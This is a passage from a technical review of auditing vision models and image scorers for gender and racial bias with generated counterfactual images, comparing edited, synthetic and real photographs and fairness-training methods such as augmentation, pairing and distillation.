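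One measure is self-similarity, the average similarity between the model's codes for pictures of the same group. A higher value means the model represents the group as less varied. The other measure is how often the model recognises the person's gender.

| Pictures | Self-similarity, men | Self-similarity, women | Gap | Gender recognised, men | Gender recognised, women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
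| Real photographs | 0.433 | 0.504 | 0.071 | 78.4% | 92.8% | 14.4 |
| Skin-only edits | 0.525 | 0.592 | 0.067 | 92.3% | 97.2% | 5.0 |
| *SocialCounterfactuals* | 0.653 | 0.672 | 0.019 | 99.5% | 99.9% | 0.5 |

Each gap runs in the same direction in all three sources. The edits reproduce the gap in self-similarity almost exactly, although both groups look more uniform in them than in real photographs. But for gender recognition, the edits show only about a third of the real gap, and the wholly synthetic pictures show almost none.

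The gap between the error rates for men and women is probably smaller in the edited images because a generator asked for "a man" tends to draw an unmistakable one, whereas real photographs include people who are far away, half hidden or hard to classify. The model makes fewer mistakes on the easier pictures, which limits how large the gap can be. The ratio of the error rates changed less. The model misclassified men 3.0 times as often as women in real photographs and 2.8 times as often in the edited ones. An auditor could have learned from the edits that the model made more mistakes on men, but would have badly underestimated how many. The comparison covers one model and one attribute, and the table has no margins of error.

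Visual quality does not explain the result, at least as the usual scores measure it:

| Score | Real photographs | Skin-only edits | *SocialCounterfactuals* | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS (higher is better) | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Aesthetic score (higher is better) | 3.76 | 3.61 | 4.49 | 3.79 |
| ImageReward (higher is better) | −2.12 | −2.20 | −2.11 | −1.41 |
| FID (lower is better) | – | 17.0 | 54.9 | 32.6 |
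| CMMD (lower is better) | – | 0.359 | 0.496 | 0.250 |

The first three scores come from models that imitate human ratings. They are higher for *SocialCounterfactuals* than for the real photographs, by margins that range from slight to large, even though it did worst at reproducing the real bias scores. They seem to reflect polish more than realism. FID and CMMD measure the distance from the real photographs. The edits do best on FID, but they have an advantage because most of each edited picture is copied from a real one.

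The researchers also fine-tuned the CLIP model on different mixtures of real and edited pictures. "Person preference" below is the share of pictures for which the model scores the caption "a photo of a person" higher than "a photo of a man" or "a photo of a woman". The last column shows accuracy on ImageNet, a general test of object recognition.

| Pictures used for fine-tuning | Person preference, men | Person preference, women | Men recognised | Women recognised | ImageNet |
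|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.05 | 98.6% | 98.4% | 70.2% |
| Real men and women | 0.39 | 0.09 | 98.9% | 97.4% | 70.0% |
| Real men, and women made from them | 0.99 | 0.98 | 96.9% | 96.8% | 69.2% |
| Men made from women, and women from men | 0.98 | 0.73 | 29.5% | 98.3% | 67.7% |
| All real and edited pictures | 0.03 | 0.07 | 97.1% | 91.2% | 63.3% |

The third mixture removed a large imbalance in person preference but slightly reduced accuracy. It did not improve gender recognition, which was already balanced on this test. The fourth mixture made the model fail to recognise most men. In its training pictures, every man wore the clothes of a woman in the original photograph, so the model may have learned to associate women's clothes with the word "man". Preserving the clothes makes an audit cleaner, but here it created a new false correlation in the training data.

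### Models that score pictures

HPS and ImageReward are reward models, which score a picture's quality or its match to a caption. Developers use these scores to filter training data, choose among a generator's outputs and tune the generator. A bias in the scores can therefore spread to every picture the generator makes.

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, tested this by letting reward models improve pictures. A generator $G$ draws a picture from random noise $\varepsilon$ and a caption $p$, and small changes to the noise raise the reward $R$ step by step:

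$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = \varepsilon_t + \eta\,\nabla_{\varepsilon_t}\big[K(\varepsilon_t) + \lambda R(G(\varepsilon_t, p), p)\big].$$

Here $\eta$ sets the step size, $K$ keeps the noise within its normal range, and $\lambda$ is 1 to raise the reward or −1 to lower it. The researchers began with noise that produced, for example, an Asian female doctor from the caption "a photo of a doctor". A better picture should ideally still show an Asian woman, but raising the HPS score turned 89.2 percent of the non-White people White, compared with 76.1 percent for ImageReward and 36.2 percent for CLIP. White people nearly always stayed White. When the researchers lowered the score, non-White people mostly kept their race, so the drift comes from the scores themselves and not just from repeatedly altering the noise.

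The researchers determined race by comparing each picture's CLIP code with the average codes of people who had stated their race. HPS is a modified version of CLIP, so the optimisation may have exploited weaknesses that also affect the race measurement. This probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because ImageReward uses a different architecture and produced nearly as strong a drift.

In a further test, the captions named the person's race and gender. Raising the PickScore reward increased the share of pictures that a classifier flagged as sexual by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

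To find the source of these effects, Abdel Magid and colleagues scored the pictures in three synthetic counterfactual collections, including *SocialCounterfactuals*. For each caption they fitted

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{race} + \beta_2\,\text{gender} + \beta_3\,(\text{race} \times \text{gender}) + \text{error}.$$

HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest, even for captions with words such as "dishonest". A scorer that merely associated White people with good qualities would have ranked them lower for those captions, as VQAScore did. With captions about occupations, men's and women's faces each tended to score higher for jobs held mostly by their own gender. This effect was weaker in *SocialCounterfactuals*, whose pictures include uniforms and workplaces, than in a collection that shows only faces.

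Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge that the pictures in a set also differ in details such as earrings, facial hair and backgrounds, and that a true counterfactual for race is not well defined. They did not repeat the scoring on real photographs.

### Skin lightness in synthetic and real faces

A later study, *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026), shows why the missing comparison matters. Xu tested four scorers on 54 synthetic faces and 210 real ones, lightening or darkening the skin by up to 15 units on a scale from 0 to 100 and leaving the rest of the picture unchanged.

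The edit shifts pixel values without using a generative model. It doesn't make anyone look like a person of another race, which would also involve changing hair and facial features. The experiment therefore tests whether synthetic faces give the same result as real ones under an identical edit, but not whether a generative model can swap identities accurately.

Xu reports three quantities for each scorer. The first is the penalty, meaning how far the score falls on average when the skin changes in either direction. The second is the asymmetry, which is negative if darker versions score higher than lighter ones. The third is the selection drift. Suppose a developer keeps the best-scoring picture out of every four. The drift is the difference in skin tone between the pictures kept this way and pictures kept at random. Xu measured it in degrees, using a standard formula from dermatology:

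$$\text{skin tone} = \arctan\!\left(\frac{L^* - 50}{b^*}\right)\cdot\frac{180}{\pi},$$

where $L^*$ is lightness and $b^*$ is yellowness. Negative drift means darker skin. An asterisk marks values that Xu could not distinguish from zero.

| Scorer | Asymmetry, synthetic | Asymmetry, real | Drift, synthetic | Drift, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Aesthetics | −0.211 | +0.032 | −26.1° | +0.2°* |
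| PickScore | −0.051* | −0.008* | −5.2° | −3.2° |
| HPSv2 | −0.0027 | +0.0022 | −14.3° | +4.3° |
| ImageReward | +0.014* | +0.016* | −0.2°* | −1.3°* |

An auditor who used only synthetic faces would have reported that LAION-Aesthetics strongly favours darker skin, enough to shift the selected pictures by about one step on the six-step skin-tone scale that dermatologists use. On real faces, the preference is much weaker and is for lighter skin, and the selected pictures show no such shift.

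Of the twelve comparisons (four scorers, three quantities each), only four were strict reversals, meaning the effects were significant on both generated and real faces but in opposite directions. Three of the four came from HPSv2, whose asymmetry and penalty are tiny. Of the other eight effects, two disappeared on real faces, two kept their direction but shrank, one appeared only on real faces, and three were undetectable on both. These results are better evidence that synthetic audits are unreliable than that they consistently get the direction wrong.

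Xu blames how the image generator renders different skin tones, and the differences in lighting and composition that come with them. This can't fully explain the asymmetry, which is measured by comparing lighter and darker versions of the same picture. The synthetic faces come from only three scenes and three random seeds, so they may share a feature, such as bright lighting, that makes darker skin score better. A larger and more varied synthetic set might have given the same result as the real one.

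Xu notes that the experiment neither confirms nor refutes the racial rankings that Abdel Magid and colleagues found. But it does suggest that lightness alone doesn't explain HPS's rankings, because selection by HPSv2 on synthetic faces drifted towards darker skin, the opposite of what a preference for White people would suggest.

Xu also looked for differences between the seven racial groups in the real photographs. For LAION-Aesthetics, the largest difference between two groups seemed significant (p = 0.014). But seven groups form 21 pairs, and the largest of 21 differences will often look large by chance. Xu therefore shuffled the group labels many times to see how large a difference arises by chance, and the LAION-Aesthetics result was no longer significant. Only the differences for HPSv2 remained significant. The same shuffling would provide the baselines that MaxSkew and MaxToxicity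 lack.

### Placebo edits

On real faces, LAION-Aesthetics and PickScore gave the original picture about the highest score and gave lower scores to versions edited to have lighter or darker skin. The lower scores could come from the change in skin tone or from the editing itself. To find out which, Xu used placebo edits, which alter a picture in a similar way without changing the attribute under study.

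The most informative placebo applied the same change in lightness to everything except the skin. Of two others, one rotated the colours of the whole picture and the other blurred it. The table shows the penalty for each edit on the 210 real faces. A negative value means the edit raised the score.

| Edit | LAION-Aesthetics | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightness of the skin | 0.074 | 0.088 | 0.012* | −0.001 |
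| Lightness of everything else | 0.060 | 0.108 | 0.010* | −0.002 |
| Colours | 0.032 | 0.095 | −0.040 | −0.004 |
| Blur | 0.436 | −0.354 | 0.162 | −0.013 |

LAION-Aesthetics penalised changing the background 0.81 times as much as changing the skin (95 percent interval 0.54 to 1.19), and PickScore penalised it 1.22 times as much (0.91 to 1.62). Xu concludes that these two scorers penalise changes to the original photograph wherever they occur. That is the most plausible reading, though the interval for LAION-Aesthetics is also consistent with a skin penalty almost twice the background penalty.

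An auditor can subtract the placebo's effect from that of the real edit. With $s$ for the score, $x$ for the original and $x^{\mathrm{pl}}$ for the picture after the placebo, the estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[s(x^{\mathrm{cf}}) - s(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[s(x^{\mathrm{pl}}) - s(x)\big].$$

Suppose a program gives a portrait 70 points, then 60 after an auditor darkens the skin. The drop could be due to the darker skin or to the editing itself, so the auditor also darkens the background of the original portrait by the same amount. If that lowers the score to 66, then 4 of the 10 points are due to the editing and 6 to the skin. If it lowers the score to 60, there is no evidence of bias.

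The placebo has to resemble the real edit. LAION-Aesthetics penalised blur about six times as heavily as a change of skin, so an auditor using blur as the placebo would have subtracted far too much. Rotating the colours instead would have removed less than half the penalty, and the auditor would have attributed the rest to skin. A background edit is also unsuitable if the background matters to the task, as it might for a program that guesses people's occupations.

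Several audits described earlier have controls of this kind, such as the brightened pictures of Dash and colleagues and the paraphrases of Yang and colleagues. The face edits by Chen and colleagues have a partial control. Each photograph has ten edited versions, including one with the person's own race and gender. The audit compares edited versions only with each other, so any general sign of editing appears in all the images compared.

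The edits can still differ in size, since turning a man into a woman takes more changes than redrawing him as a man. Chen and colleagues checked whether this mattered by separating the versions that kept the original gender from those that changed it. The gap in estimated salary between men and women was 0.112 in the first group and 0.148 in the second, compared with 0.129 overall. The larger gap in the second group suggests that the mismatch between face and body partly affects the estimates, but most of the gap remains when the gender is unchanged. However, this check is less controlled because the unchanged men and women come from different photographs.

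A placebo can't detect a feature that changes only when the attribute does. The editor described earlier turned the engineer's eyes to the side when it made him a woman. If the auditor has it redraw him as a man for the placebo, his eyes stay where they were and the attention program gives the same answer. The comparison therefore seems to confirm that the program reacts to sex, when it actually reacts to gaze.

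### Classifiers whose bias is known

Real photographs are also an imperfect standard, a problem that simulated data avoid. *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (Ma, Quinzan and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for whether a diagnostic model depends on a patient's race. An encoder turns an X-ray into a code, a second network removes information about race from the code, and a diffusion model generates a version of the X-ray for each race. A statistical test then checks whether the diagnoses depend on the version.

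To measure how often the test is right, the researchers trained 1,000 classifiers on simulated data. The inputs were lists of numbers rather than images, and they came from known equations, so the researchers could compute the correct counterfactuals. For each classifier, they calculated the share of cases in which changing the attribute would leave the expected prediction the same. They counted a classifier as biased if this share was below 80 percent and as nearly invariant if it was above.

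The test flagged 96.1 percent of the biased classifiers and 22.0 percent of the nearly invariant ones. If 100 out of 1,000 classifiers were biased, the test would flag 96 of them and 198 of the other 900, so about two thirds of its flags would be false. When so few classifiers are biased, a flag is a reason to investigate further, and a pass is fairly reassuring.

The 22 percent is partly due to the threshold, which counts a classifier as nearly invariant even if its predictions change in 15 percent of cases. Flagging such a classifier is not really a mistake. For the simplest type of simulated data, the rate fell to the 5 percent that the statistical test allows. Two other counterfactual methods, one of them an adaptation of ImageCFGen, still flagged at least a quarter of the invariant classifiers on some types of data. Simple comparisons of groups missed many of the biased classifiers.

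On two collections of real chest X-rays, the test by Ma and colleagues also flagged 96.3 and 95.7 percent of the biased classifiers, and 15.3 and 14.7 percent of the least biased ones. These figures don't independently confirm that the test works on real images. Nobody knows the correct counterfactuals for real X-rays, and the researchers estimated each classifier's bias with codes from the same generative model that produced the edited X-rays. If that model makes a disease fainter when it changes race, the mistake can affect both the test and the bias estimates they used to judge it.

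### Choosing a design

Each design suits a different question:

| Design | What it can show | What can mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly generated sets | Rare harms, and differences across many combinations of attributes | The generator's habits; people who are unusually easy to classify |
| Face edits in real photographs | Reactions to a face when the scene stays the same | The choice of editor; a small number of photographs |
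| Pixel shifts in real photographs | Reactions to one measurable property, with a close placebo | The property is only part of race or sex |
| Unedited real photographs | How a model treats the people it will meet | Clothes, settings and other differences between groups |
| Simulated data | How often an audit reaches the right answer | Data far simpler than photographs |

Suppose an auditor tests a program that guesses whether someone is a manager. If it rates women lower in both edited portraits and ordinary photographs, the finding is fairly secure, because the two tests are unlikely to share a flaw. If only the edited portraits show a difference, she should try a placebo edit and a second image editor before reporting bias.

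If the program's results differ between women and men only on the ordinary photographs, and not on the edited ones, the program may be responding to clothes or backgrounds, or the edits may have been too weak. Women who use the program may still get worse results. To estimate how many do, the auditor needs real photographs of the people who will use it.

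## Does training on generated counterfactuals make models fairer?

Training on edited images usually makes a classifier's answers change less often when someone edits the sex of the person in an image, but it does not always make the classifier treat actual men and women more equally. In the most thorough test on photographs, the gap between men's and women's error rates stayed about the same.

### Adding edits and pairing them

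The simpler method is augmentation. For every training photograph $x_i$ with label $y_i$, the developer adds the edited version $x_i^{\mathrm{cf}}$ with the same label, and trains the classifier $h$ to minimise

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\ell\big(h(x_i), y_i\big) + \ell\big(h(x_i^{\mathrm{cf}}), y_i\big)\Big],$$

where $\ell$ is the usual classification loss. If the task is to detect blond hair, every blond woman now has a blond male counterpart, so sex becomes less useful as a clue. The classifier can still be 90 percent sure about one of them and 60 percent sure about the other.

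Pairing penalises that difference directly. With $f(x)$ for the classifier's internal features or its raw scores, the developer adds

$$\lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\lVert f(x_i) - f(x_i^{\mathrm{cf}})\big\rVert^2$$

to the loss on the original photographs. A larger $\lambda$ brings the two answers closer together. If it is too large, the classifier can satisfy the penalty by giving everyone the same answer.

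### CelebA-CF and LFW-CF

To test these methods, Jung and colleagues used InstructPix2Pix to edit 720 photographs from CelebA and 632 from LFW, another collection of faces, with instructions such as "turn the man into a woman". The classifiers had to detect blond hair in CelebA and smiles in LFW.

Five people then judged every pair by nine bodily features, including facial hair, jawline, brow ridge and hairline. The editor tended to remove make-up when making women look male, so the guidelines allowed make-up to change too. The final sets included only pairs that at least three raters accepted, 230 for CelebA-CF and 144 for LFW-CF. Five other raters found that sex had changed correctly in 96.5 percent of the CelebA-CF pairs and 98.6 percent of the LFW-CF pairs.

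The raters rejected 80 percent of the edits to images of men in CelebA but only 57 percent of the edits to images of women. About two thirds of the pairs in CelebA-CF therefore start from a woman, so its flip rate mostly measures the effect of making women look male.

### Fewer flips, but no smaller gap

The table gives averages over four training runs, in percent or percentage points. The flip rates come from the edited sets, and the accuracy and equalized-odds gaps come from the original test photographs. Two of the methods were designed for group fairness. Reweighting gives more weight to rare combinations of sex and label, and feature matching makes the classifier's internal features similar for men and women.

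| Training | CelebA accuracy | CelebA flip rate | CelebA gap | LFW accuracy | LFW flip rate | LFW gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.53 | 10.26 | 47.10 | 90.85 | 18.06 | 7.66 |
| Augmentation | 95.41 | 4.65 | 44.71 | 90.34 | 12.15 | 7.86 |
| Pairing | 94.10 | 2.53 | 51.01 | 89.77 | 9.20 | 8.74 |
| Reweighting | 95.16 | 5.50 | 24.21 | 90.87 | 18.68 | 6.92 |
| Feature matching | 94.37 | 4.61 | 19.00 | 90.47 | 16.07 | 2.15 |
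| Feature matching and augmentation | 93.78 | 3.87 | 14.36 | 89.90 | 19.36 | 2.47 |
| Distillation | 93.08 | 4.44 | 13.23 | 89.26 | 7.94 | 1.88 |

On CelebA, pairing reduced the flip rate from 10.26 to 2.53 percent, or from about 24 of the 230 pairs to about 6. It did not reduce the equalized-odds gap, which rose from 47.10 to 51.01 points. That rise could easily be chance, because the gap under ordinary training had a standard deviation of 5.6 points between runs. The smaller rise on LFW could also easily be chance.

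Reweighting roughly halved both the flip rate and the gap on CelebA, even though it uses no edited images. Jung and colleagues write that methods designed for group fairness have little effect on flips, which is true on LFW but not on CelebA.

### The hair-length problem

Jung and colleagues blame attributes that are correlated with sex but not caused by it, such as hair length. An edit that changes only the body leaves the hair as it was, so pairing the original and edited images doesn't train the classifier to ignore hair length.

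In the example of 10,000 faces, 80 percent of the women and 2 percent of the men have long hair. Suppose a classifier labels everyone with long hair as blond and everyone else as not blond. Its label stays the same when an edit changes only the body, so its flip rate is zero. If blond people have long hair as often as others of their sex, it correctly labels 80 percent of blond women and 2 percent of blond men, a gap of 78 percentage points.

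Their theorem limits how large the gap can be. Let $X_Y$ be the part of the image that shows the label (here, hair colour) and $X_G$ the part that shows hair length. For a counterfactually fair classifier,

$$\big|P(\hat{Y}=y' \mid A=0, Y=y) - P(\hat{Y}=y' \mid A=1, Y=y)\big| \le \sum_{X_Y} P(X_Y \mid Y=y)\,\max_{X_G, X_G'} d(X_G, X_G'),$$

$$d(X_G, X_G') = \big|P(\hat{Y}=y' \mid X_Y, X_G) - P(\hat{Y}=y' \mid X_Y, X_G')\big|.$$

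The right-hand side measures how much changing hair length can alter the answer while hair colour stays the same. If changing hair length cannot alter the answer, the gap is zero. In the example, the limit is 100 points and the actual gap is 78, so the theorem describes a worst case and does not predict that pairing will widen the gap. The proof also assumes that visible hair colour is unrelated to sex among people with the same label. If blond men tend to have darker blond hair than blond women, a gap can remain even when the classifier ignores hair length.

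To see whether hair length matters in practice, Jung and colleagues used another editor to lengthen or shorten the hair in 160 CelebA photographs. The ordinary classifier's prediction changed for 15.3 percent of them and the paired classifier's for 20.4 percent, a difference of only about eight faces. They attribute this to a classifier relying more on one easy clue when it is trained to ignore another. They found the same pattern in a more controlled test on small pictures of objects, where two kinds of image distortion stood in for sex and hair length.

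The classifiers' errors on the edited faces also fit this explanation. On those faces, the equalized-odds gap was 15.9 points for the ordinary classifier and 62.8 for the paired one. The ordinary classifier probably uses both face and hair, and their effects partly cancel in an edited picture because a man's face now has a woman's hair. If the paired classifier relies on hair alone, no such cancellation reduces its gap.

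### Learning from an ordinary classifier

The remedy is the distillation in the last row of the table. Jung and colleagues first train an ordinary classifier, the teacher. For each pair they average its features $f_T$ for the two pictures,

$$t_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f_T(x_i) + f_T(x_i^{\mathrm{cf}})\big],$$

and then train a second classifier, the student, with the extra penalty

$$\mu\,\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\lVert f(x_i) - t_i\rVert^2 + \lVert f(x_i^{\mathrm{cf}}) - t_i\rVert^2\Big).$$

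The full method also keeps the pairing penalty. Both pictures in a pair have the same target, which makes the student's predictions agree, but the target comes from a classifier that relies less on hair length than one trained on pairs does.

Distillation reduced the gap from 47.1 to 13.2 points on CelebA and from 7.7 to 1.9 on LFW. It also reduced the flip rates, and the student changed its answer for only 10.9 percent of the faces with edited hair. Accuracy fell by 2.5 points on CelebA and 1.6 on LFW. The choice of teacher matters, since distilling from a paired classifier still left a CelebA gap of 34.5 points.

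That can't be the whole explanation, because the student is much fairer than its ordinary teacher, whose gap was 47 points. Averaging the two pictures may also help. On CelebA, feature matching with augmentation did about as well as distillation, given how much its results varied between runs. On LFW, its flip rate was 19.4 percent, compared with 7.9 percent for distillation.

### The same editor in training and testing

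The training edits also came from InstructPix2Pix, with the same instructions as the test edits but different guidance weights. Raters rejected about two thirds of the CelebA edits made for testing, and nobody filtered the training edits, so many of them probably had faults too.

A paired classifier learns to ignore whatever the editor regularly changes, which includes the jaw and beard but also the missing make-up and any other traces the editor leaves. The test edits contain similar traces, so part of the fall from 10.26 to 2.53 percent may come from ignoring those traces, and the fall probably overstates how much less the classifier relies on sex. Test edits from a second editor would help separate this effect from reduced reliance on sex. The equalized-odds gap does not have this problem because it is measured on unedited photographs.

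Jung and colleagues also tested the effect of faulty training edits, using the pictures of objects. They made half of the faulty edits almost identical to the originals and let the other half change the correct label too. With distillation, the results were:

| Faulty training edits | Flip rate | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.85% | 7.30 |
| 20% | 2.77% | 11.41 |
| 40% | 2.94% | 12.88 |
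| 60% | 3.01% | 14.94 |

The gap doubled while the flip rate hardly moved, so a low flip rate is no evidence that the training edits were good. Even the worst row is still better than ordinary training, which had a gap of 27.46. Edits can also do harm by preserving too much. For example, a CLIP model trained on edited images of men in women's clothes stopped recognising most real men.

### When counterfactual and group fairness agree

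Earlier work on tabular data suggested that counterfactual fairness implies group fairness. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) prove that a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity, meaning it gives positive answers at the same rate in every group. The proof requires the noise to be independent of the protected attribute.

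The screening test shows why. A counterfactually fair employer can accept everyone whose $U$ is above some threshold. If $U$ has the same distribution among men and women, the employer accepts the same share of each. In photographs, a body-only edit keeps hair length fixed, so hair length serves as $U$. But hair length is strongly correlated with sex, so the proof no longer applies.

Demographic parity also differs from equalized odds. If 30 percent of women and 5 percent of men are blond, a classifier that labels the same share of each group blond has to make mistakes, and its error rates will differ between the groups.

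Rosenblatt and Witter also argue the converse, that any predictor satisfying demographic parity becomes counterfactually fair if we define its output as the noise. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) accepts their first result but rejects this one. The objection is right for an audit, because the causal model should describe how people's features arise, and the auditor is not free to choose whichever model makes the predictor look fair. The smile detector in the coin example satisfies demographic parity, but every answer flips under the second model.

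Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, show that the matching group criterion depends on how the protected attribute and the outcome came to be related in the data:

| Source of the relation | Example | Matching criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the recorded outcome | Police record more of the crimes that one group commits | Demographic parity |
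| Selection by outcome | Sick people and richer people are more likely to have lab tests | Equalized odds |
| Selection by other features | A bank has data only on its customers, who differ in finances and group | Calibration |

Calibration means that, among people who receive the same prediction, the outcome is equally common in each group.

These matches require that nothing influence both the protected attribute and the other variables. The features that the attribute affects must also add no information about the outcome once the attribute and the remaining features are known. Effects must not cancel exactly, which rules out the second coin model. For equalized odds, any open connection between the attribute and the features it does not cause must run through the outcome.

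For Anthis and Veitch's theorem to apply to the blond-hair task, hair length would therefore have to be unrelated to sex among blond people and among people who are not blond. Because the two are related, the theorem gives no reason to expect a small equalized-odds gap, and the CelebA results do not contradict it.

A simulation tested the three matches on income data with an invented protected attribute. In each case, the matching criterion was off by at most 0.004, while the other two were off by 0.08 to 0.82. The simulation has the assumptions built in, so it can't show whether real data satisfy them.

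Some of the conflict between the two kinds of fairness on CelebA also comes from edits that change sex but not hair. If the edits also changed hair length, a classifier that relies on hair would change its predictions.

### The cost in accuracy

Zhou and colleagues calculate the lowest possible cost of perfect counterfactual fairness. They assume that the noise is independent of the protected attribute and that each record determines its noise exactly. If $\phi^*$ is the most accurate predictor without a fairness requirement, the most accurate fair one averages its predictions for a person and that person's counterfactual:

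$$\phi_{\mathrm{CF}}(x, a) = P(A=a)\,\phi^*(x, a) + P(A=a')\,\phi^*(x', a').$$

The mean squared error rises by

$$\sigma_A^2\;\mathbb{E}_U\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid U, A=a] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid U, A=a']\big)^2\Big],$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ is the variance of the attribute, coded as 0 or 1.

Suppose the employer wants to predict a later test result that, on average, equals the screening score. The best prediction is 17 for the man and 13 for his female counterpart. With equal numbers of men and women, the fair prediction is 15 for both. That is 2 points from the best prediction in each case, so the average squared error rises by 4.

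If only a tenth of the applicants are men, the fair prediction is 13.4. The average squared error then rises by 1.44, but the predictions are 3.6 points off for men and 0.4 for women. A small rise in average error can therefore fall almost entirely on the smaller group.

When the counterfactuals are wrong, predictions can still differ within a true pair. In the same calculation, suppose the employer believes that men gain 3 points instead of 4. With equal numbers of men and women, the man with 17 points now gets a prediction of 15.5, and his true counterpart with 13 points gets 14.5. In general, if every estimated counterfactual is within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the true one, and the predictor changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the average difference within true pairs is at most $L\varepsilon$. This guarantee may be weak for images, since small changes in a picture can change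 a classifier's output a lot.

When the counterfactuals are estimates, Zhou and colleagues recommend augmentation, so that the predictor also learns from the kind of record the generator produces. They keep the original label even where the person's outcome would have been different, because a fair predictor has to make the same prediction for both versions of the person. In a simulation based on the law school data, augmentation gave lower error than earlier methods at the same level of unfairness. They did not test it on images.

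Testing on biased data can give a misleading estimate of how much accuracy a fair model loses. In Anthis and Veitch's simulation of misrecorded outcomes, a counterfactually fair predictor was less accurate than an ordinary one on the biased data (77.0 versus 82.8 percent) but more accurate on data without the errors (82.0 versus 80.3 percent).

Average accuracy also doesn't show which groups benefit. Joo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Fair Latent Space for Intersection of Fairness and Explainability*, rearrange the codes of a generative model so that the label and the protected attribute occupy separate parts. They then classify from the label part, without training on edited images. For detecting bushy eyebrows in CelebA, this reduced the equalized-odds gap between men and women from 18.4 to 1.6 points. Average accuracy fell from 89.4 to 78.2 percent, but accuracy for the combination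 of sex and label with the lowest accuracy rose from 24.2 to 76.0 percent.

### Contrastive learning on X-rays

Medical researchers often have many X-rays but few diagnoses to train on. Contrastive learning uses the unlabelled ones. Training brings together an encoder's codes for two views of the same image, usually made by cropping it or changing its brightness. If $z_i$ and $z_j$ are these two codes, the loss is

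$$-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)},$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ measures similarity, $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss separates similar codes from dissimilar ones, and the sum covers all the other codes in the batch.

In *Robust image representations with counterfactual contrastive learning*, Roschewitz, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) use a counterfactual as the second view in contrastive learning. In one experiment, they changed the patient's sex in the counterfactual, which teaches the encoder to ignore sex. They then trained a simple pneumonia classifier on the encoder's output, using only real X-rays, and tested it on real X-rays of men and women.

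Ordinary contrastive learning had worked less well for women than for men in all three datasets. With the sex edits, the ROC-AUC for women on PadChest, a Spanish collection, rose by 2 points with 3,249 labelled X-rays and by 1 point with 16,247. On CheXpert, an American collection, it rose by 5 points with 1,381 labelled X-rays and by 3 with 3,452. Men's results also improved slightly on both datasets. On the third dataset, the gap narrowed partly because men's results got a little worse, which fairness researchers call levelling down.

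These gains are more convincing than a lower flip rate because the test used no edited images. The edits used in training were fairly weak, since a classifier recognised the new sex in only 77 percent of them. But the experiment doesn't show whether the pairing helped or just the extra images. Roschewitz and colleagues report that comparison for edits that imitate different X-ray and mammography machines, but not for edits that change sex. For the machine edits, pairing usually did better than adding the same images unpaired.

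### Edited patients or new ones

A generative model can also produce X-rays of imaginary patients, which may work as well as editing real X-rays. Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026) compared the two approaches in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*. They selected X-rays from CheXpert so that most men were healthy and most women had a pleural effusion, and added an equal number of synthetic X-rays with the opposite pattern. Some of these were real X-rays edited to add or remove the effusion, and others showed imaginary patients.

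When 5 percent of each sex broke the pattern, the best set of edits raised the classifier's ROC-AUC from 81.8 to 84.3. When there were no exceptions, edits that followed a causal graph raised it only from 50.3 to 52.7, barely above guessing. The small gain is another result of the overlap problem, because the generator's training data contained none of the combinations it had to draw.

They also tested classifiers on MIMIC, a separate collection of real X-rays. The ranges cover three ways of deciding which other attributes change along with the disease:

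| Synthetic X-rays added | ROC-AUC | Gap between sexes | Gap between age groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8729 | 0.0214 | 0.0867 |
| New patients | 0.8899–0.8922 | 0.0187–0.0199 | 0.0519–0.0697 |
| Edited patients | 0.8905–0.8967 | 0.0194–0.0202 | 0.0622–0.0774 |

Both approaches made the classifier somewhat more accurate. The added images were meant to correct the link between sex and disease, but the gap between the sexes hardly changed. The gap between age groups shrank more, and for each of the three methods it shrank further with new patients than with edited ones.

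The method that relied only on correlations in the data improved fairness across ages the least. Effusions are more common in older patients, so when the method removed an effusion from an X-ray, it also tended to make the patient look younger. The added X-rays therefore strengthened the link between age and disease while weakening the link between sex and disease.
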